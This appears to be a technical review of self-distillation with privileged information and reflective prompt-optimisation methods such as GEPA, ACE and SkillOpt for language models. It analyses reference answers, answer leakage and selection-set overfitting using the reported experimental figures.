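A Qwen3 model uses the same weights whether thinking mode is on or off. With it on, the model reasons at length before responding. With it off, the prompt template inserts an empty reasoning section, and the model responds directly. In Adhinarta and colleagues' tests, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model solved 63.1% of problems with thinking mode on and 19.3% with it off.

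During OPSD, the thinking teacher treats the student's direct response as the start of a reasoning trace. Suppose traces usually open with "Okay", and the teacher gives that word a probability of 90% while the student gives it 1%. The derivative for that word is 0.01 − 0.90 = −0.89, so the update makes the student more likely to open its response like a reasoning trace. This update and similar ones at later positions teach the student to reason at length with thinking mode off, and they don't require the reference answer.

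The students' responses changed in this way. With thinking mode off, the 8-billion-parameter model's responses grew from about 3,600 tokens to between 9,750 and 15,500, depending on the reference. In up to 70% of responses, students of thinking teachers also wrote the marker that ends a reasoning section, although the prompt had already closed that section. The untrained Qwen3 models never did this.

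Qiu and Agarwal call this effect reasoning arbitrage. The student gains an ability with thinking mode off that it already has with thinking mode on. Even the best 8-billion-parameter student scored 44.6% with thinking mode off, far below the untrained model with thinking mode on. Ordinary fine-tuning on the worked solutions gave 50.0%.

OLMo-3-7B-Instruct can't switch thinking mode on or off, so Adhinarta and colleagues used a separate thinking model from the same family to teach it. Its score rose by 13.8 points on average over the three kinds of reference, compared with 3.6 points when it was its own teacher.

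Arbitrage does not directly explain gains in tests with thinking mode on, but these gains were small except in the smallest model. Because both modes share weights, training in one can also change the other. Zhang and colleagues found that, with or without a reference, the largest gains came on problems that Qwen3-1.7B had never solved in four attempts with thinking mode off but solved 62% of the time with it on.

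Shrestha and Tessier tried to trace the student's learning to one of two parts of the teacher's signal. If T is the teacher's distribution with the reference, N its distribution without it and S the student's, then

$$\log T-\log S=(\log T-\log N)+(\log N-\log S).$$

The first part on the right is the effect of the reference, and the second is the effect a teacher would have if it saw only the problem. With a thinking teacher and an 8-billion-parameter model, the student's predictions moved more in the direction of the second part than the first. But when the researchers computed both parts from a different problem, the student's changes matched them almost as well, so the match does not show that the student learned specifically from either part.

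### From the teacher's prompt to the student's answers

The solution could fail to help at several points between the teacher's prompt and the student's answers. Qiu and Agarwal divide this process into four stages and test each separately.

The first stage tests whether the teacher can use the solution. The teacher received problems that the model had failed in all 12 earlier attempts, then unfinished attempts that already contained a mistake. The table shows the percentage of responses that succeeded.

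| Model | Hard problems: problem only | Shuffled | Correct | After a mistake: problem only | Shuffled | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.9 | 1.1 | 40.5 | 48.5 | 41.5 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.1 | 1.7 | 64.2 | 66.0 | 51.0 | 88.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0 | 1.4 | 58.6 | 63.0 | 53.5 | 88.5 |

The correct solution matters here, and a shuffled one is useless or harmful. Some of the teacher's success came from copying, since a third of the improved responses to hard problems closely reproduced the supplied solution.

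The teacher was much worse at finding mistakes. Qiu and Agarwal took 200 attempts per model, cut each one off at two points, before and after its first mistake, and asked the teacher whether each piece was correct so far. Even with the solution, the teacher flagged only 13% to 25.5% of the pieces that contained a mistake. It judged both pieces of an attempt correctly in at most 13% of cases, while random guessing would do so in 25%. Unreadable replies counted as wrong, which lowered these figures somewhat. The teacher can evidently finish a solution without knowing where the student went wrong, probably because it can follow the reference.

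The second stage is whether the solution improves the token-level targets. A useful teacher should disagree more with wrong attempts than with right ones. In most settings, a wrong attempt drew the larger disagreement only about half the time, as it would by chance. Zhang and colleagues measured something similar with the average score of a rollout y,

$$\Delta(y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{n=1}^{|y|}\big[\log p_T(y_n)-\log p_S(y_n)\big],$$

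by subtracting the average Δ of wrong attempts from that of right attempts at the same problem. When the reference was a full reasoning trace, the difference was positive for text written with thinking mode off and negative for text written with it on. The same teacher, with the same reference, can therefore favour right attempts in one kind of text and wrong attempts in another.

Nguyen and colleagues, whose results Qiu and Agarwal summarise, also found that token scores were hardly better than chance at separating right from wrong attempts on AIME 2025. The scores did separate them in biology, where training also worked better.

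An average over a whole attempt could miss a few very useful tokens. To check for this, Qiu and Agarwal had the student write four short continuations from a point just before a mistake. They chose one by the informed teacher's scores and one by the student's own probabilities, then measured how often each led to a correct answer. The teacher's choice was better by 5.7 points for the smallest model, but the differences for the two larger models (+0.7 and −1.2) were within the noise.

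Useful targets exist. At 135 positions in the 4-billion-parameter model's attempts, choosing in hindsight between the student's preferred token and the teacher's would have raised success by an estimated 11.3 points. But a critic trained to make this choice did no better than chance on new cases.

The third stage tests whether the student learns. After about 16 passes over the same problems, students solved more of them at least once in eight attempts, with or without a reference. To test for new ability, the researchers used problems that the model had failed in all 16 attempts with thinking mode off. After training, the students solved these in only 3% to 7% of attempts in that mode, but in 62% to 78% with thinking mode on. These sets had only 11 to 60 problems, so 16 passes meant 30 updates or fewer.

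Last, the student has to use what it has learned. Qiu and Agarwal fine-tuned students on verified corrections that the informed teacher had written for unfinished attempts containing a mistake. The students got better at predicting new corrections, but they recovered from mistakes less often than students trained with standard OPSD. Training on corrections alone also left the 4-billion-parameter model's competition average 7.3 points below the untrained model's. The experiment was small, and the models already solved its problems about 90% of the time, which left little room for improvement.

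### Whether the updates increase reward

Shenfeld and colleagues' case for self-distillation assumes that the informed teacher is close to π\*, the policy that best balances reward against distance from the current student π. Adhinarta and colleagues derive a consequence that they can test. Since π\* = π exp(R/β)/Z, where R is the reward,

$$\nabla D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\left(\log Z-\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right)\nabla\log\pi(y)\right]=-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)].$$

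The log Z term disappears because ∇log π averages to zero, as in the derivation for critics. Moving towards an ideal teacher would therefore follow the policy gradient, the direction that raises expected reward fastest. This also holds for forward KL when rewards are 0 or 1.

They computed each method's update for the untrained model and measured its cosine similarity to a GRPO gradient on held-out problems, which estimates the direction that raises reward on those problems. A similarity of 1 means the two point the same way, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

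In mathematics, GRPO with thinking mode off scored between 0.02 and 0.17 across the four Qwen3 sizes, while all 24 versions of OPSD scored between −0.21 and −0.07. The choice of reference made little difference to OPSD's scores. For example, with a thinking teacher at 8 billion parameters, the similarity was −0.160 with the correct reference and −0.157 with either control. In programming, SDPO scored lower than GRPO for all three models, but its score was below zero only for Qwen3-8B.

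This is evidence against the assumption that the informed teacher is close to ideal. But a negative similarity doesn't mean training will make the student worse. The 8-billion-parameter students of thinking teachers improved greatly with thinking mode off, which is also the mode used to compute the held-out gradient. The measure describes only a very small first step, and it may favour GRPO because it uses a GRPO gradient as the standard.

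### Evidence that the reference adds something

Qiu and Agarwal also found a gain that reasoning arbitrage can't explain. When both teacher and student have thinking mode on, a problem-only teacher in standard OPSD produces no update. Purified OPSD, which tries to remove the solution's unwanted influence from the targets, still raised the scores of all three Qwen3 models by 0.7 to 1.9 points here, while standard OPSD lowered them by 1.9 to 3.6 points. With the same loss, the purified targets raised OLMo-3-7B-Think's average from 55.8% to 58.5%, while the standard targets lowered it to 52.4%.

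Targets made with a solution can therefore improve a student, but this comparison doesn't show that the solution has to be correct or present. Purified OPSD compares the teacher with a copy that has the solution but not the problem. With an empty reference, their predictions would still differ, because only the teacher would see the problem. A purified run with an empty or shuffled reference would show how much the solution itself contributes.

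Zhang and colleagues found that the reference made a small contribution to the gains. They wrote six versions of each reference, from the bare answer to a full reasoning trace, all ending in the same answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with a thinking teacher and tested it with thinking mode on. The student gained 1.8 points when the teacher had no reference, 1.7 with another problem's answer, 2.4 with the correct answer or the full trace, and 3.1 with a polished solution. The polished solution's 1.3-point lead over no reference is not statistically significant after correcting for the six versions tested.

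The reference helped more with SmolLM3-3B, a model from another family. A full trace added 2.0 points over no reference after 50 steps, although by step 100 all the students were worse than the original model. For Qwen3-1.7B, replacing a polished solution or a list of key steps with one from another problem lowered accuracy by about 2 points in single runs. This result disagrees with the studies in which shuffled references did as well or better.

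Shrestha and Tessier found that the benefit of a correct reference varied with the model and the training data. With a thinking teacher, the reference improved results on three mathematics competitions at 4 billion parameters and on two at 1.7 billion, but it gave no consistent advantage at 8 billion. On science problems, it did not help at 4 billion and lowered all three scores at 1.7 billion. They ran each condition only once.

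A reference may help more when it contains facts the student couldn't work out from the task alone. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares 16 kinds of privileged information on three agent benchmarks. Observations from the environment, strategies that account for the student's mistakes, and detailed records of successful runs often improved learning, though less consistently for thinking models.

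Most of the controls used Qwen3 and OLMo models with at most 14 billion parameters, short training runs, and tasks whose answers a program can check. They provide little evidence about larger models or about tasks such as writing, where a reference may describe a standard that the model can't infer from the prompt.

### The earlier dispute over classifiers

Researchers had already disagreed about whether privileged information helps ordinary classifiers. Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024) repeated earlier experiments in *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information* and concluded that most of the reported gains had other causes.

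In one of these experiments, Lopez-Paz and colleagues gave the teacher each example's exact position relative to the boundary between two classes. With 200 training examples, this raised the student's accuracy from 88% to 95%. Provodin and colleagues got a similar result, but the advantage disappeared with more data. Without privileged information, the classifier reached 92% with 500 examples and 95% with 2,000.

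Such a gain should shrink as the data grow. Write x\* for the privileged information and y for the label, which is 0 or 1. A perfect teacher's soft label is E[y | x, x\*], and its average over everything that x\* could be is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[y\mid x,x^*]\,\big|\,x\,\big]=\mathbb{E}[y\mid x],$$

which is also the average of the true labels. The teacher gives the student the same target with less noise. Suppose 70% of biopsies that look a certain way are cancerous. The pathologist's reports put three quarters of them in a group with a 90% risk and the rest in a group with a 10% risk. The soft labels still average 70%, but their variance is 0.12, compared with 0.21 for the true labels. The student would need a little over half as many soft labels to estimate the risk equally well. With plenty of examples, either kind of label would do.

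Other gains came from stopping training too early or from a change in the model's design. In a digit-recognition experiment, the teacher's advantage appeared after 50 passes over the data but disappeared when all the models trained for longer. Another method, TRAM, adds a second output to the network that receives the privileged information during training. When Provodin and colleagues replaced that information with zeros, TRAM did equally well on their test problem. This control serves the same purpose as removing the reference in OPSD. Similarly, a 2014 study that they cite found that Vapnik's SVM+ gave the same results as an ordinary support vector machine when random numbers served as the privileged information.

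They also tested both methods on four real datasets. The first two rows of the table show a ranking score, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The other rows show accuracy in percent.

| Task | No privileged information | Generalized distillation | TRAM | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting purchases | 63.1 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 73.2 |
| Heart disease | 61.6 | 61.1 | 61.6 | 67.4 |
| Hazardous asteroids | 90.3 | 90.3 | 90.3 | 91.4 |
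| Smoking or drinking | 69.1 | 69.1 | 66.5 | 73.1 |

The privileged information made the teacher better on every dataset, but neither method made the student better. For predicting purchases, this information was whether the shopper had clicked on the item or put it in the cart, which happens only after the system has to make its prediction. Provodin and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out a benefit in other cases. They found one when they repeated the boundary experiment, where training on 200 examples with nearly perfect privileged information worked about as well as training on 2,000 without it.

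## Guidance written by a reviewer that sees scores and reference answers

A reviewer, which may be a copy of the student or a stronger model, improves the student's prompt instead of its weights. The reviewer's written guidance stays in the prompt when the student is in use, but it helps only if what the reviewer learned from problems with known answers also applies to new problems.

### The reflection loop

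Most methods repeat the same steps:

1. The student attempts a few training problems with its current prompt.
2. A program scores the attempts and passes them to the reviewer with any feedback it has, such as error messages or reference answers.
3. The reviewer works out what went wrong and rewrites the instructions.
4. The student tries the new instructions on the same problems, on a selection set, or on both.
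5. If the score rises, the program keeps the new instructions. Otherwise it goes back to the old ones.

Suppose the student substitutes x = 2 into 3x² + 2x − 5 before differentiating, gets the constant 11, and differentiates that to get 0. GRPO would reduce this attempt to a single number, a reward of 0. A reviewer that sees the attempt next to the reference answer, 14, can write "differentiate first, substitute afterwards", which also helps with other problems. It could also write "the answer is 14", which would pass a test on the same problem but wouldn't help on separate ones. Even when guidance is tested on separate problems, it can overfit the selection set in subtler ways.

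### GEPA

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) built *GEPA* (short for Genetic-Pareto), a version of this loop that later work often uses for comparison. GEPA improves systems that call a model several times with different prompts, such as a question-answering system that searches Wikipedia, summarises what it finds, and then writes a second search query.

GEPA starts with the original prompts as its first candidate. In each round, it picks a candidate, runs it on three training problems and has the reviewer rewrite one of its prompts. If the average score on the three problems rises, GEPA adds the new version to its pool of candidates and scores it on the whole selection set. At the end, it returns the candidate with the highest average score on that set.

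The reviewer's hidden information depends on the task. For the question-answering system, it includes which documents the system missed. For requests with strict formatting rules, it lists the rules the response broke. GEPA also has the reviewer put any "niche and domain specific" facts into the new prompt, because the student may not have them later.

Three problems are too few to test a rewrite reliably. If the student solves each problem half the time regardless of its prompt, a useless rewrite still scores higher than the old prompt in 34% of cases. The selection set, with up to 300 examples, has to filter out these rewrites. GEPA uses most of its rollouts for this step, and needed only 79 to 737 training rollouts to find its best prompts.

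Always rewriting the prompt with the best average score can leave the search stuck on one idea, so GEPA compares prompts on each selection problem separately. Suppose prompt A solves problems 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves 3 and 4, and prompt C solves only 1. GEPA drops C because A does at least as well on every problem and better on some. The remaining prompts form the Pareto set. A is among the best on three problems and B on two, so GEPA picks A for the next rewrite 60% of the time and B 40%. B has the lower average, but it contains something useful for problem 4 that A lacks. On four tasks with Qwen3-8B, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, while always choosing the prompt with the best average raised it by 6.1.

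### GEPA compared with reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on six tasks, using Qwen3-8B. The table shows test scores in percent. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on every task.

| Task | Original prompts | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (checking claims against several documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
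| PUPA (getting outside help without leaking private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench (strict formatting rules) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA averaged 54.9% and GRPO 48.9%. The paper's claim that GEPA used up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO comes from IFBench, and counts only the 678 rollouts GEPA needed to find its best prompt. GEPA's full searches used 3 to 13 times fewer rollouts than GRPO.

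Nearly all of GEPA's lead comes from the two tasks that involve document search. On HotpotQA, the original prompt for the second search was only an instruction to produce a query from the question and a summary. A prompt that GEPA wrote for another model, GPT-4.1 Mini, includes the instruction to look for whatever the first search missed. With GRPO, the model would have to learn this by trial and error. GRPO did better on AIME, where the task needs little explanation. The comparison therefore partly measures how much the original prompts left out.

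*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026), a later replication, fits this reading. The team ran the official GEPA code with two newer models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. GEPA improved neither model on their version of HotpotQA, which supplies ten paragraphs with each question, so the model doesn't have to write search queries. On 250 problems from MATH-500, GEPA raised accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek and from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen. DeepSeek's gain came mainly from giving complete answers that the grader could read, while Qwen also solved more problems correctly.

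Agrawal and colleagues also measured how far scores fell between the selection set and the test set. The drop was smaller for GEPA's instructions than for prompts built from worked examples, whereas an earlier study had found that examples carried over better. But the drop also reflects differences between the two sets, since the IFBench test set contains formatting rules that the selection set does not, and the AIME selection problems come from earlier years. In one case, a variant of GEPA that merges candidates returned prompts that scored 28.2% on the IFBench test, well below the original prompts' 36.9%, although the search returns a new candidate only if it does at least as well as the original on the selection set.

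### A growing list of lessons

Rewriting a whole text can erase much of its content. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that repeatedly rewrote its accumulated notes. In a single step, the notes shrank from 18,282 tokens to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model had scored without any notes.

The ACE method stores lessons as separate items and counts how often the student marked each one helpful or harmful. After each training problem, the reviewer draws lessons from the attempt, and a second call to the model turns them into a few new or changed items. An ordinary program then adds these to the list and removes near-duplicates.

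Unlike GEPA, ACE doesn't test an item before adding it to the list. It therefore needs fewer rollouts (357 on one benchmark, compared with GEPA's 1,434), but the list depends heavily on the reviewer's judgement and the feedback the reviewer gets. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) reports that its method reached higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer rollouts.

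Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested how much ACE depends on the reference answers, or labels, using DeepSeek-V3.1 in every role. AppWorld tests agents that write code to operate apps such as email. In FiNER, the model chooses the correct tag out of 139 for items in financial reports, and in Formula it does financial calculations. The table shows scores in percent.

| Method | AppWorld | FiNER | Formula |
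|---|---|---|---|
| No learned guidance | 42.4 | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| GEPA, with labels | 46.4 | 73.5 | 71.5 |
| ACE, with labels | 59.4 | 78.3 | 85.5 |
| ACE, without labels | 57.2 | 71.1 | 83.0 |

Labels made little difference on AppWorld, where the agent can see when its code fails. On FiNER, nothing in the task shows that a tag is wrong, and almost all of the gain disappeared without labels. Most of the gain on Formula remained, though the reason is less clear. Perhaps a model notices a faulty calculation more easily than a wrong tag.

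The researchers also let ACE learn during the test by updating its list after each answer. On FiNER, it scored 76.7% with labels. Without them it scored 67.3%, which is worse than with no guidance. The model sees each label only after answering the question, so the label can't help with that answer. But the higher score applies only where the model keeps receiving correct answers in use.

With one pass through AppWorld's training tasks, ACE averaged 55.1% without the separate reviewer and 56.8% with it, compared with a baseline of 42.4%. Most of the improvement therefore came from storing detailed lessons, even though the reviewer is central to the method.

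### SkillOpt's bounded edits

*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) combines small edits with a strict test. The guidance is a skill, a document of instructions for one kind of task. The student attempts 40 training tasks with the current skill, and the reviewer studies the failures and successes separately in batches of eight. The reviewer proposes additions, deletions and replacements instead of writing a new document. It then merges the proposals, drops duplicates, contradictions and suggestions that suit only one example, and ranks the rest.

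Each step makes at most four edits to the skill, and this limit falls to two as training goes on. The new version replaces the old one only if it scores strictly higher on the selection set. If it doesn't, the reviewer sees the failed edits and the drop in score for the rest of that pass through the data, so it can avoid repeating them.

At the end of each pass, the reviewer compares results on the same 20 tasks under the previous skill and the current one. It then writes longer-term advice in a part of the document that ordinary edits can't change. This advice must also pass the selection test. The finished skills contain 300 to 2,000 tokens and result from one to four accepted edits.

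With GPT-5.5, SkillOpt raised the average score on six benchmarks from 58.8% to 82.3%. Skills written by human experts averaged about 73.5%, as did GEPA's prompts. SkillOpt's average is probably somewhat too high, because its headline scores on three of the benchmarks (87.3%, 80.7% and 66.9%) equal the best test scores from trials in which Yang and colleagues varied the edit limit and schedule. The default settings gave 87.1%, 77.5% and 61.3%.

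The evidence that the edit limit itself helps is weak. Removing it lowered the three default scores by 2 to 4 points. But on the mathematics benchmark, where the loss was largest, what appear to be the same default settings scored 61.3% in one comparison and 56.5% in another, a gap larger than the loss. On spreadsheet tasks, removing both the advice written after each pass and the reviewer's private notes on which edits had worked lowered the score much more, from 77.5% to 55.0%.

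Giummarra and colleagues also tested SkillOpt. On MATH-500, it raised Qwen3.8-27B's score by 3.6 points and DeepSeek V4 Flash's by 0.4. On HotpotQA, it lowered both models' scores, although the edits had passed the selection test.

### What the reviewer should see

GEPA's reviewer is asked for specialised facts, while SkillOpt's reviewer discards advice that suits only one example. *What Should the Reflector See?* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) compared choices like these within a single search procedure modelled on GEPA. Qwen3.5-9B was both student and reviewer, with thinking mode off. In each of 20 rounds, the reviewer usually wrote five new prompts, each based on a separate group of three attempts. The best new prompt advanced to the selection set only if it beat the old prompt on the three problems in its group.

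They tested nine strategies on two competition mathematics benchmarks (LiveBench-Math and OlympiadBench), graduate-level science questions (GPQA), HotpotQA and IFBench. The table shows percentage-point gains on held-out test sets.

| Strategy | LiveBench-Math | Average of the other four | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures only | 33.7 | 1.5 | 8.0 |
| Balanced mix of failures and successes | 28.2 | 2.3 | 7.5 |
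| Random mix and no examples, in alternate rounds | 12.6 | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| Random mix, with domain facts requested | 12.9 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| No examples, but new prompts tested on three | 12.2 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Random mix, with domain facts forbidden | 10.5 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Random mix | 13.3 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Random mix, with the model judging which prompt is best | 8.5 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| No examples | 6.8 | 0.0 | 1.4 |

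Reading only failures gave the largest average gain, but nearly all of it came from LiveBench-Math. Some multiple-choice questions in this set ask for the chosen letter five times in a row, but the grader marked "EEEEE" wrong when the key had "E". The winning prompt instructs the model to ignore such requests and box a single letter as the final answer. The prompt from the balanced mix also calls for one letter in the box. Four of the other prompts tell the model to repeat the letter as requested, and the remaining three don't mention the request. Much of the difference in scores is therefore probably due to this quirk of the grader rather than better mathematics.

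No strategy was best in every setting. On GPQA, every strategy that changed the prompt lowered accuracy. On HotpotQA, six of the nine searches found nothing better than the original prompt. Each result comes from a single search, so another run might rank the strategies differently.

Testing prompts on examples seems to have mattered at least as much as letting the reviewer read examples. A reviewer that saw only the task description and the current prompt gained 1.4 points when its first suggestion went straight to the selection set, and 4.5 when the search first tested five suggestions on three examples each. A reviewer that read a random mix of attempts gained 3.6. The reviewer without examples is a control much like a problem-only teacher, and much of the gain again did not depend on seeing the hidden information.

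Zhou and Cheng tested whether a reviewer's guidance should include domain facts. They asked one reviewer to write down the facts, formulas and pitfalls that the examples revealed, and told another to write so generally that a reader couldn't tell whether the guidance was for organic chemistry or number theory. Asking for facts gave scores that were 0.9 points higher on average. Scores were 6.2 points higher on HotpotQA and 2.4 higher on LiveBench-Math, but 0.2 lower on GPQA, 1.5 lower on IFBench and 2.2 lower on OlympiadBench.

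The whole average advantage comes from HotpotQA, where the search that forbade facts kept the original prompt. The difference therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the facts. Reviewers also didn't always supply facts when asked. The resulting LiveBench-Math prompt includes rules for polynomial roots and logarithmic inequalities, but the OlympiadBench prompt is almost entirely general advice.

### When the answer key stays in the loop

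In all the methods above, the student never has the answer to a test question while working on it. But some early evaluations of self-correction, in which a model reviews and revises its own answer, used the answer key during the test to stop the revisions as soon as the answer was right. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated the procedure with and without the key, allowing up to two rounds of revision. The table shows accuracy in percent.

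| Model | Benchmark | First answer | Revised, key decides when to stop | Revised twice, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

When a model revises only the answers that the key marks wrong, it can't spoil a right answer, and each revision is an extra attempt, so the score can't fall. Even guessing does well under this rule. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so a model that starts at 75.8% and replaces each wrong answer with a random untried option would correct a quarter of its misses in the first round and a third of the rest in the second, reaching 87.9%. GPT-3.5's 89.7% is barely better than that, and GPT-4's 85.5% is worse than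 the 91.0% it would have reached by guessing.

Without the reference answers, the model has to determine whether to change an answer. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on about three quarters of the GSM8K problems. When it did change an answer, it turned right answers into wrong ones more often than the reverse.

Huang and colleagues found a related flaw in tests where the revision request contained information missing from the first prompt. In one task, the model had to write text using every item on a list of concepts. An earlier study had reported that self-correction raised coverage from 44% to 67%, but its first prompt hadn't clearly asked for all the concepts. When Huang and colleagues added that requirement to the first prompt, the first attempt covered 81.8%, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%. The same concern applies to GEPA's gains over very short starting prompts, since a person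 could have supplied some of the missing explanation without any search.

Later models are better at correcting themselves. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), researchers inserted errors into models' reasoning. Every model tested could correct some of these errors without outside feedback, but the errors still clearly lowered every model's score except DeepSeek-R1's. Inserted errors may also be easier for a model to notice than its own.

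## How written guidance comes to fit the examples it is scored on

Written guidance can score well on the examples used to develop it and still do little for new ones. One cause is answer leakage, when the reviewer copies training answers into the guidance. Another is choosing among candidates on a small selection set, where the chosen candidate may have scored too high by luck. This can happen even if the guidance contains no answers, only general advice such as "check your arithmetic".

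Written guidance can score higher on the questions it was written from because it contains their answers, and it can score higher on the selection set by luck. Neither gain carries over to a held-out test set, so a disappointing test score doesn't show which of the two was the cause.

### A research agent with an answer key in its prompt

Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate copying from luck in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*. Their agent searches a fixed collection of news articles and writes a report with citations. One part plans the work and another searches, each with its own prompt. The agent ran on GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5, as the reviewer, rewrote both prompts using GEPA.

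Each report gets a reward between 0 and 1. A report without the correct answer gets 0. The others get a weighted average of four scores, which measure whether the cited pages exist, are relevant and support the claims, and whether the citations are numbered properly. Language models judge relevance and support, and also judge correctness when simple text matching is inconclusive.

The researchers used 24 tasks for training, 24 for selection and 500 for testing, with no topic shared between the sets. GEPA produced six new candidates in 240 rollouts. On the selection set, the best candidate scored 0.874 and the original prompts 0.672, a gain of 0.202. On the test set, the same candidate scored 0.781 and the original prompts 0.702, a gain of 0.079 (95% confidence interval 0.051 to 0.107), which is less than half the gain on the selection set.

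Nearly half of the words in the winning prompts were in a list of training questions with their answers and source addresses. The list included, for example, the date of a central bank's policy and the name of a company's product. It appeared in the first new candidate and grew in later ones. GEPA's request for specialised facts may have encouraged this.

### What the answer key was worth

The memorised answers are unlikely to have inflated the selection score, because they answered training questions and the selection tasks shared no topics with the training tasks. Memorisation and inflation did rise together across the candidates, but this may be because both grew as the search went on.

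Lumer and colleagues also checked whether the key helped on the questions it came from. They scored the original and the winning prompts on the 24 training questions and on 96 new questions about the same topics. The key contained answers for half of these topics.

| Questions | Number | Original prompts | Winning prompts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training questions, topics in the key | 12 | 0.606 | 0.695 | 0.089 |
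| Training questions, other topics | 12 | 0.783 | 0.874 | 0.090 |
| New questions, topics in the key | 48 | 0.559 | 0.630 | 0.071 |
| New questions, other training topics | 48 | 0.627 | 0.781 | 0.154 |

The answer key did not visibly improve results on the questions it covered. One likely reason is that the agent seldom needed it. With the original prompts, the agent already answered 92% of the training questions correctly, and that rate did not change. Some entries in the key also did not match the reference answers. An answer key could help much more on a task where the model can't look up the answer.

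These groups are too small for firm conclusions. If gains varied between tasks as much as they did on the test set, the 95% interval around the gain of 0.090 on all 24 training questions runs from about −0.04 to 0.22. That range includes the 0.202 seen in selection, so the two gains may not differ as much as the researchers argue. For a group of 12, the margin is about 0.18 either way. The smaller gain on new questions about topics in the key (0.071 against 0.154) could also be due to chance, so it doesn't show that the key did harm. The separation of topics is the better evidence that memorisation did not inflate the selection score.

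### Luck on a selection set of 24 tasks

*The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) uses a cartoon about jelly beans to illustrate how selection creates false findings. Anyone who tests enough colours of jelly bean for a link with acne will eventually find one that passes the usual threshold for significance, even if no real link exists. With 20 colours, the chance of at least one such false finding is 64%.

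The same calculation is possible for prompts. Suppose that all six of GEPA's candidates were exactly as good as the original prompts. On the test set, the change in reward from one task to the next had a standard deviation of about 0.32. The average change over 24 tasks therefore has a standard error of

$$\frac{0.32}{\sqrt{24}}\approx 0.065.$$

The largest of six independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. So the best of the six worthless candidates would appear to gain about 0.08 (1.27 × 0.065).

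The selection gain was 0.123 larger than the test gain. Six worthless candidates would produce an apparent gain at least that large about one time in six, so luck is a plausible explanation. The errors are not independent, though, because every candidate is compared with the same score for the original prompts. If that score contributes half of the variance in each comparison, the expected gain from luck drops from 0.08 to 0.06. The original prompts also scored 0.030 lower on the selection tasks than on the test tasks. If that was bad luck, it made every candidate look better.

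Lumer and colleagues repeated the whole search twice more.

| Run | Selection gain | Test gain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 | 0.123 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 | 0.160 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 | 0.034 |

The test gain was clearly positive in every run, averaging 0.107, but the difference between the two gains varied almost fivefold. The researchers attribute this variation to noise because they would expect memorised content to have a steadier effect. That argument is weak by itself, since the prompts differed between runs and may have contained different amounts of memorised content. But the size of the variation is consistent with noise, as the three differences have a standard deviation of 0.065, the same as the standard error calculated above.

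The researchers blame both a noisy judge and the small number of tasks. In another experiment, they had the judge score each selection attempt three times and used the average, which should have reduced the noise. The selection gain still exceeded the test gain by 0.049, compared with 0.043 for a single scoring. This casts some doubt on the judge's role, and the small number of tasks may matter more. But each figure is an average of only two runs, so noise in the judge's scores may still contribute.

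### What carried over to new topics

The winning prompts also contained general rules: begin with the answer, attach each citation to a single claim, check that the cited page supports it, and cite only pages in the collection. The reviewer could find such rules because the feedback it received covered each part of the reward separately and included the judges' reasons for the weakest citations.

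When the researchers replaced this feedback with a single number, the gain disappeared. They ran each version twice and scored the resulting prompts on the same 120 test tasks.

| Feedback to the reviewer | Selection gain | Test gain |
|---|---|---|
| Separate feedback on each part | 0.118 | 0.075 |
| The same, with only three possible levels of reward | 0.150 | 0.079 |
| The same, averaged over three scorings | 0.109 | 0.059 |
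| A single number | 0.040 | −0.021 |

When the feedback was only a single number, one run found no improvement to accept. The other improved on the selection set but got worse on the test tasks, apparently by about 0.04, which is within the noise for 120 tasks. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the gain required detailed feedback than that single-number feedback does harm.

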